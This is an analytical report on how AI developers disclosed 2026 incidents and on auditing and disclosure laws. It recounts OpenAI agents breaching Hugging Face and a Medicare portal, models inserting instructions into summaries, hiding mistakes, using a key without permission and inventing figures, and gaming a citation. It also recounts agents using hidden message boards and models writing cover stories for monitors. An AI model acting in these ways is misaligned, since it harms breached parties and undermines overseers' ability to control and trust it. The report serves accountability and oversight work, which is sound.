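| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
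| Three companies (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A newspaper |
| Meta's case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 September | Meta |

The last three rows have gaps, so the companies can't be ranked by how quickly they disclosed their incidents. Anthropic published its own case, but at least three months after the earliest breach. OpenAI's two cases are documented well enough to compare with each other.

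| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the event until OpenAI learned of it | 9 days | 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI told those affected | Same day | 29 days |
| From OpenAI's learning of it until the public knew OpenAI was involved | 1 day | 43 days |

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known that there was anything to disclose. The unravelling argument would predict OpenAI's faster response to the Hugging Face attack, since silence is safer when outsiders don't know that a result exists.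 But that attack was also much more serious, which may be enough to explain the difference.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives a delay one day longer than OpenAI's own dates do. For nearly all of that time, OpenAI didn't know that its models were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about the company's own systems. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

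In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was accurate, and OpenAI credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack. But OpenAI did not give the date of its discovery, which came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June an alert led responders to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken over an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made some repairs and resumed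 its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

The date "OpenAI learned" therefore depends on which employees count as OpenAI. The report says that leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, and acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this more bluntly as missing the signs and failing to act on them.

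OpenAI published these embarrassing details itself. It also commissioned a review from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, but asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In their 91-page analysis, they could examine the attack closely but not the missed warnings of May and June, so readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of those weeks.

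Three days after the first statement, other AI executives were demanding more information. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after completing a review with outside advisers, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report came out 36 days after the first statement. Before then, OpenAI posted updates and gave a talk at a security conference. On 28 July it disclosed that the models had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests, and said it was notifying the services' owners.

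OpenAI also had to clarify its first statement, which had called the more capable of the two models involved "pre-release". A week later, it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The early disclosure had presumably led some readers to assume that this model was about to go on sale, but one sentence in an update was enough to correct that.

### The Medicare portal

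OpenAI found the Australian breach in August, when it searched the records of earlier training and tests because of the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

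The agency checked that inbox once a day and didn't read the email until the following afternoon. It confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a security hole. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese announced it on 24 September.

OpenAI notified Australia by email 83 days after the breach, counting both dates in Australian time. Most reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, give the figure as 84 days because they combine the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the breach for the first 54 days. The remaining 29 are harder to excuse. The government was responsible for the last 14 days before the announcement, although a phone call to the right official would probably have shortened that delay.

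According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company does need some time to check what happened, because a false alarm wastes the victim's time, but OpenAI had told Hugging Face within a day, when its investigation had barely started. The email Services Australia eventually received was five paragraphs long, though it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

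OpenAI also told Services Australia by email that the model was able to "create and read back a small test file on the server", a detail that it seems to have left out of its public account. Albanese said that the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account mentioned only health statistics and file names, and so did not support his claim. The email confirmed his basic point, though one small file is less alarming than his wording suggests. Both sides agreed that there was no evidence of access to patient records.

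Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. California already requires the largest developers to report some incidents, but KQED points out that its law excludes the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

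### OpenAI's misalignment reports

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed another incident. They had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define when and how it would share misalignment incidents.

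On 16 September, OpenAI published its reporting rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI uses "misalignment" for any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate and whether to tell the public.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further investigation, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed timetable. According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case.

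The firm deadlines therefore apply to the less serious cases. The reason is that a company that describes a break-in before the victim has fixed the hole may help other attackers. In the more serious cases, OpenAI says it will publish an initial notice "as soon as possible", but OpenAI decides when that is.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia six days before it published the framework, but did not mention the Medicare breach in the framework or the six reports that accompanied it. Services Australia had confirmed the security hole only the day before publication, so naming the portal would have been risky. OpenAI could have disclosed that one of its agents had entered a government website without saying which. The Australian documents suggest that officials would not have welcomed even that, since some worried that OpenAI would make the breach public before the government was ready.

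The six reports cover smaller incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* summarise them:

- An unreleased research model inserted unrelated instructions into the summaries it wrote to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 of these summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes.
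- A model looking for a California county's earnings figures used an access key without permission, failed to get the figures and made them up.
- A model that had to cite a web page for its answer about large lakes uploaded the answer and cited that.
- Agents used an internal software store as a message board.
- Agents who were supposed to use only local files shared them through a public website.

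Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered most of the incidents. OpenAI had known about the altered summaries for 38 days, about Sol's instructions for 69 days, and about three other cases for 114 days, since 25 May. These delays are all far longer than the new deadlines allow. The case of the lakes appears to date from October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard about it. OpenAI's employees had already described the message board at the security conference in August.

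OpenAI had little to gain from publishing most of this, and no outsider had exposed the model that invented a county's earnings. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it often waited until it had several cases or a new system card to put them in. Under the framework, it will publish a case even if it hasn't yet fixed the problem.

But OpenAI still decides which cases the public sees. It warns that the reports don't show how often its models misbehave. Readers can't work that out themselves, because they don't know how many cases employees flagged or how many the safety staff chose not to publish. Outsiders have no equivalent of the FDA's list of drug trials, but even a running count of flagged and published cases would show how many were missing without revealing details that could help an attacker. OpenAI says it plans to develop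 more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

### What employees can say

Employees may know about results that their company hasn't published, but for years OpenAI's former staff had a strong reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

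OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have been there. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Until the Vox report, outsiders could have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had no complaints, because outsiders could not have known that some had signed away the right to complain.

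In 2026 many people at AI companies talked to reporters anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The sources also said that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely, and that employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

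In the replies Mills quotes, the companies don't deny any of this. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

The number of sources makes it unlikely that a few disgruntled employees invented the story. Sources who own shares in their company also stand to lose money if it delays its models. However, the article doesn't say which models hid their reasoning, in which tests or how often, and hiding it once in a million runs is a different problem from hiding it every day. Some of the sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

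OpenAI's own reports support part of the account, since they describe Sol hiding its mistakes during training. The claim that models have become impossible to contain is harder to check. The attack on Hugging Face shows that containment failed in July, but OpenAI has since changed its test environment, and no one has published measurements of how well the new one works.

The companies are discussing whether to keep their most powerful models for internal use. If they do, the reports published with releases will cover less of what they build, and staff will become a more important source of information. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said in response to the article that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Employees who testified by name could be asked which tests they meant and what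 the results were.

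## Outside auditors and disclosure laws: what has been tried and what it did

Employees who speak out take a personal risk, and most of them know only their own part of a company. An outside auditor can check claims routinely, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how much that matters, from a randomised trial among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

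### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 a court order has required plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and report to the state's pollution board. They had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for an inaccurate report, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

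Nobody trusted the audit reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The board gave most reports only a token review, and the industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board didn't act on them.

The researchers and the board randomly put about half of 473 plants on a new system for 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

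1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

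Checking one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If an auditor invents readings at ten plants, each with a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, the colleges have an 89 per cent chance ($1 - 0.8^{10}$) of visiting at least one of them.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants on the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the approximate share of readings that met the legal limit.

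| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just under the limit. For particulates (fine dust and soot), 73 per cent of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Under the new system, the auditors' share fell to 39 per cent, still above the 14 per cent that the colleges found at those plants.

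In the trial's second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm tended to report more pollution at plants where it was assigned and paid through the trial, so the results didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants on the new system also polluted less than the others. Their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in a separate survey about six months after the last audits, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported accurately, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off water or electricity to about 10 per cent of the plants.

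The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work despite the backchecks. Without backchecks, a plant could bribe the auditor it had been assigned. Under the new system, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day, and an honest auditor would then report an accurate but unrepresentative reading.

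### What carries over to AI

AI developers also choose their outside testers, which gives testers who want to be invited back a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's remedy carries over fairly directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading companies pay into a common fund, much like the central fund in Gujarat. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that the law make companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. It also recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. Withholding would then count against the company, as it does in the unravelling argument.

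Backchecks, in which a second tester repeats the first one's measurement, are harder to apply to AI. Two chemists who sample the same chimney in the same week should get similar readings, and they can settle most disagreements with their instruments. Some AI results can be checked this way. Epoch AI's reruns of a science benchmark, for example, came close to the developers' scores. But no instrument measures whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. Even the definition of harm can be disputed. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who had worked on mental health, said clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Another thought such disagreement was part of the subject and that benchmarks should preserve it.

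If regulators paid AI auditors for accuracy on questions like these, they would be paying them to agree with whoever did the backcheck. A better test might be to plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors find it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while only a few organisations can test an advanced model for dangerous abilities. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because a regulator might cut off their electricity, and accurate reports on AI models will have less effect if no one acts on them.

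### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Most outside testers work through an interface much like the one paying customers use. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that these testers can't see how a developer monitors or confines its models in-house, which is where the incidents of 2026 began. Testers may not learn much about the model either. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, cites METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that it had limited information about the model and that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

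Developers also still decide whether to have an outside test at all. In their policies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), recommends them "where appropriate". Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an arrangement that made selective reporting especially easy, because a developer could have Scale test its model and then choose whether to share the results with the US AI Safety Institute.

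Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards, which would state who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Seven of the 20 reports in their sample came from outside testers: Apollo Research, METR and the British government's AI institute. None of the seven scored a point for explaining how the testers were chosen and paid, while three of the developers' reports did. The outside testers seem to have assumed that readers would trust their independence without an explanation.

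That has begun to change. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, has written minimum operating conditions into a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped to write it, has published its own practices:

- It asks for a version of the model without safety filters, and states in its report if its access was insufficient.
- It asks some companies to cover its costs, discloses this, and never accepts funding that depends on the results.
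- It shows the developer the report before publication. The developer can point out confidential business information but can't remove a result because it looks bad.
- It states whether anything it left out affects the conclusions.

METR's contract for testing GPT-5.6 Sol was weaker on the third point because it required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish the post. Outsiders can rarely compare contracts this way. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to examine 12 evaluation projects but had to judge independence by outward signs because the contract terms weren't public. A standard for independence will be hard to enforce until evaluators publish the relevant clauses.

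### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator usually works in the developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. METR tried this first, in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The staff member found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

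In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, as a continuing arrangement. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues, writing the same month, treated most of the practical terms as still to be settled. They recommend that evaluators:

- see what employees doing similar risk assessments can see, and get a reason for any refusal;
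- work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter;
- keep editorial control, while the developer has a narrow right to redact sensitive information;
- take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

Under terms like these, evaluators could have followed up OpenAI's warning signs in May and June, which the later review didn't cover. But access doesn't make an evaluator independent. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial. A Gujarat auditor spent about three days a year at a plant, whereas an embedded evaluator may spend time with the company's staff every day. The trial is somewhat reassuring, because the same auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed. Who pays embedded evaluators and who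 can end their placement therefore matter as much as what they can see.

### What the law requires

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Legislators have therefore required developers of the most advanced models to make some disclosures. The table covers three of these regimes.

| Law | What developers must publish | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
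|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments and any outside testing | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, much as in California | An office within the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | January 2027 |
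| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the training data, and summaries of safety reports where these are needed to reduce risk | The EU's AI Office, which gets the full safety reports, and outside evaluators under the code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

These laws are too new for anyone to know whether the penalties change what companies report. As of December 2026, New York's law had not taken effect, and the European Commission had gained the power to fine developers only four months earlier.

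Grossman thought a ban on lying would make a duty to disclose unnecessary, but California has adopted both. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, except those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A developer that reported a weapons-capability test it never ran would break this rule, but one that tested half-heartedly and believed the resulting low score probably wouldn't. The ban also doesn't cover ordinary benchmark scores, so it would not have applied when Meta advertised Llama 4 with another version's rating.

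SB 53 mostly holds a company to its own framework. If the company makes a material change to it, it has to publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change. This wouldn't stop a developer from moving a threshold as its models approach it, but outsiders would at least see the move and its date.

In Europe, the regulator receives much more of the information than the public does. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories must complete a model's documentation before the model reaches the EU market and keep the documentation for at least 10 years after release. The Future of Life Institute welcomed rules on the Commission's powers that include "all levels of access granted to a provider's own employees". That would be more access than METR had when it investigated OpenAI.

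The code also calls for independent external evaluators, but a developer does not need them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for suitable evaluators and finds none. The European Commission has consulted experts on how independent and well qualified these evaluators should be.

Illinois' SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring audits. Large developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Developers would therefore hire their own auditors, as Gujarat plants did under the old system. The audit also covers only compliance with the law, so a developer could pass with weak tests as long as it had followed its published framework.

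Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern the organisations and people who check AI developers. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private organisations certify developers, who would then get some protection from lawsuits. Developers would want that protection, so they would look for the most lenient certifier unless someone else made the choice. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register can exclude fraudulent auditors, but Gujarat had certified auditors and severe penalties on paper for years while more than a quarter of the readings were falsely reported as compliant.

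The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement that no one can enforce in court. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The next day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, which does not mean that any of them broke the law. The commission enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, so it could in principle pursue a misleading claim about a model's safety or ability without a new AI law.

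### Registering an evaluation before running it

None of the laws in the table requires a public list of planned tests, so a developer can still look at the results before deciding which tests to mention. Pre-registration would take that choice away, as it did for the outcomes of registered drug trials. A plan would state the test's settings, how testers will count runs in which the model cheats, and what score would change the company's decision.

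METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the plan should state how certain runs will be counted. METR already had a usual rule for those runs, so readers knew which of its three very different estimates followed that rule. A developer without a declared rule could have picked any of the three and defended it.

Testers learn how to prompt a model by working with it, so they may not be able to write down the best elicitation in advance. A plan could set a minimum effort and let them add to it, with a dated note of each change. Medical researchers amend their protocols in a similar way.

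Publishing some plans would also reveal too much about a dangerous test. A developer could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, a short code that anyone with the document can compute but that doesn't reveal its contents. When the developer later shows the plan to a regulator, the regulator can use the code to confirm that nobody has altered it. But a company could lodge fingerprints for 27 plans and reveal only the one that turned out well, so the registry would have to show how many plans each company had lodged and what became of them.

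Registration does not prevent contamination, since a company can follow its plan exactly while testing a model that was trained on the answers. Developers would also need a reason to register, such as customers or governments that disregard unregistered results.

### Keeping the questions secret

Private test sets guard against contamination. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it shares. In July 2026, NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data in a closed environment, also to guard against contamination (NIST, 2026).

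Test questions are hard to keep secret when the developer runs the model, because every question passes through the developer's computers. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests. It also withholds the solutions to its private evaluations and reports only overall scores, so that a developer can't tell which tasks its model failed.

Secret questions can also mislead in a less obvious way. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and the University of British Columbia simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of users and 13 benchmarks over 40 monthly rounds. They used language models to make the decisions of the developers, funders and regulator in one set of runs, and simple rules in another.

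Each developer's model has a level $c_i$ of six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. Apart from random noise, its score on a benchmark is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\, c_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight that the benchmark gives to ability $i$. Users' satisfaction depends on the same abilities, but with weights that reflect what the users need. The simulation measures the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs it matches best.

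When all 13 benchmarks changed from public to private, the gap narrowed on 10 and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all 10 pairs of runs with language models. In runs with simple rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks.

This happened because the private questions tested a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. Suppose a clinical benchmark weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35. A model with 0.5 in knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning scores $0.65 \times 0.5 + 0.35 \times 0.8 = 0.605$. If the private questions happen to weight knowledge at 0.45 and reasoning at 0.55, the same model scores 0.665, though it is no more useful to doctors who need medical knowledge. In the simulation, this kind of accidental credit was common on the clinical test because developers had put more into reasoning,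 which the benchmarks as a whole rewarded.

When the private questions had the same mix as the public ones, each benchmark's gap widened in between 40 and 70 per cent of runs, with no stable pattern, so keeping questions private was not itself the problem.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers set up the simulation. They represented privacy mainly as a change in the scoring weights, and in the runs with simple rules, 93 to 96 per cent of the effect came from this change rather than from changes in developers' behaviour. The simulation therefore gives little evidence on whether secret questions discourage gaming, which is the main reason for having them. User satisfaction is also calculated with a formula, and four of the 13 results reverse if only users who care a lot about safety are counted. Dave and colleagues offer their findings as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards.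 In the meantime, the makers of private tests could check that their secret questions measure the same abilities as the public ones.

### Cost, leaks and new targets

Rigorous audits cost more than perfunctory ones. The Gujarat trial paid auditors 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the old price but only about $900 at the time. Embedded evaluators in AI will cost far more, and the developer's own staff must spend time answering their questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a designated contact at each company to limit this. California spares smaller developers by applying most of SB 53's duties only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

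The risk of leaks justifies controlling how evaluators work more than it justifies keeping them out. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises can examine sensitive systems without taking copies away. But they are also more likely to come across secrets unrelated to their task, so a company might supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work, and temporarily bar them by contract from joining a competitor.

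Stopping the audit from becoming another target is harder. Li and colleagues interviewed a benchmark developer who saw companies' safety benchmarks largely as publicity that let a company say "oh, my product is okay". A certificate could serve the same purpose. If auditors always examine the same documents on the same date, companies will prepare those documents for that date, just as some English hospitals brought in extra staff for the week in which they were measured.

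The Gujarat backchecks were hard to prepare for because neither the plants nor the auditors knew where the colleges would go next. A regulator could copy this for AI by waiting until a developer publishes a system card, picking a few of its results at random, and having someone else repeat those tests on the same version of the model.
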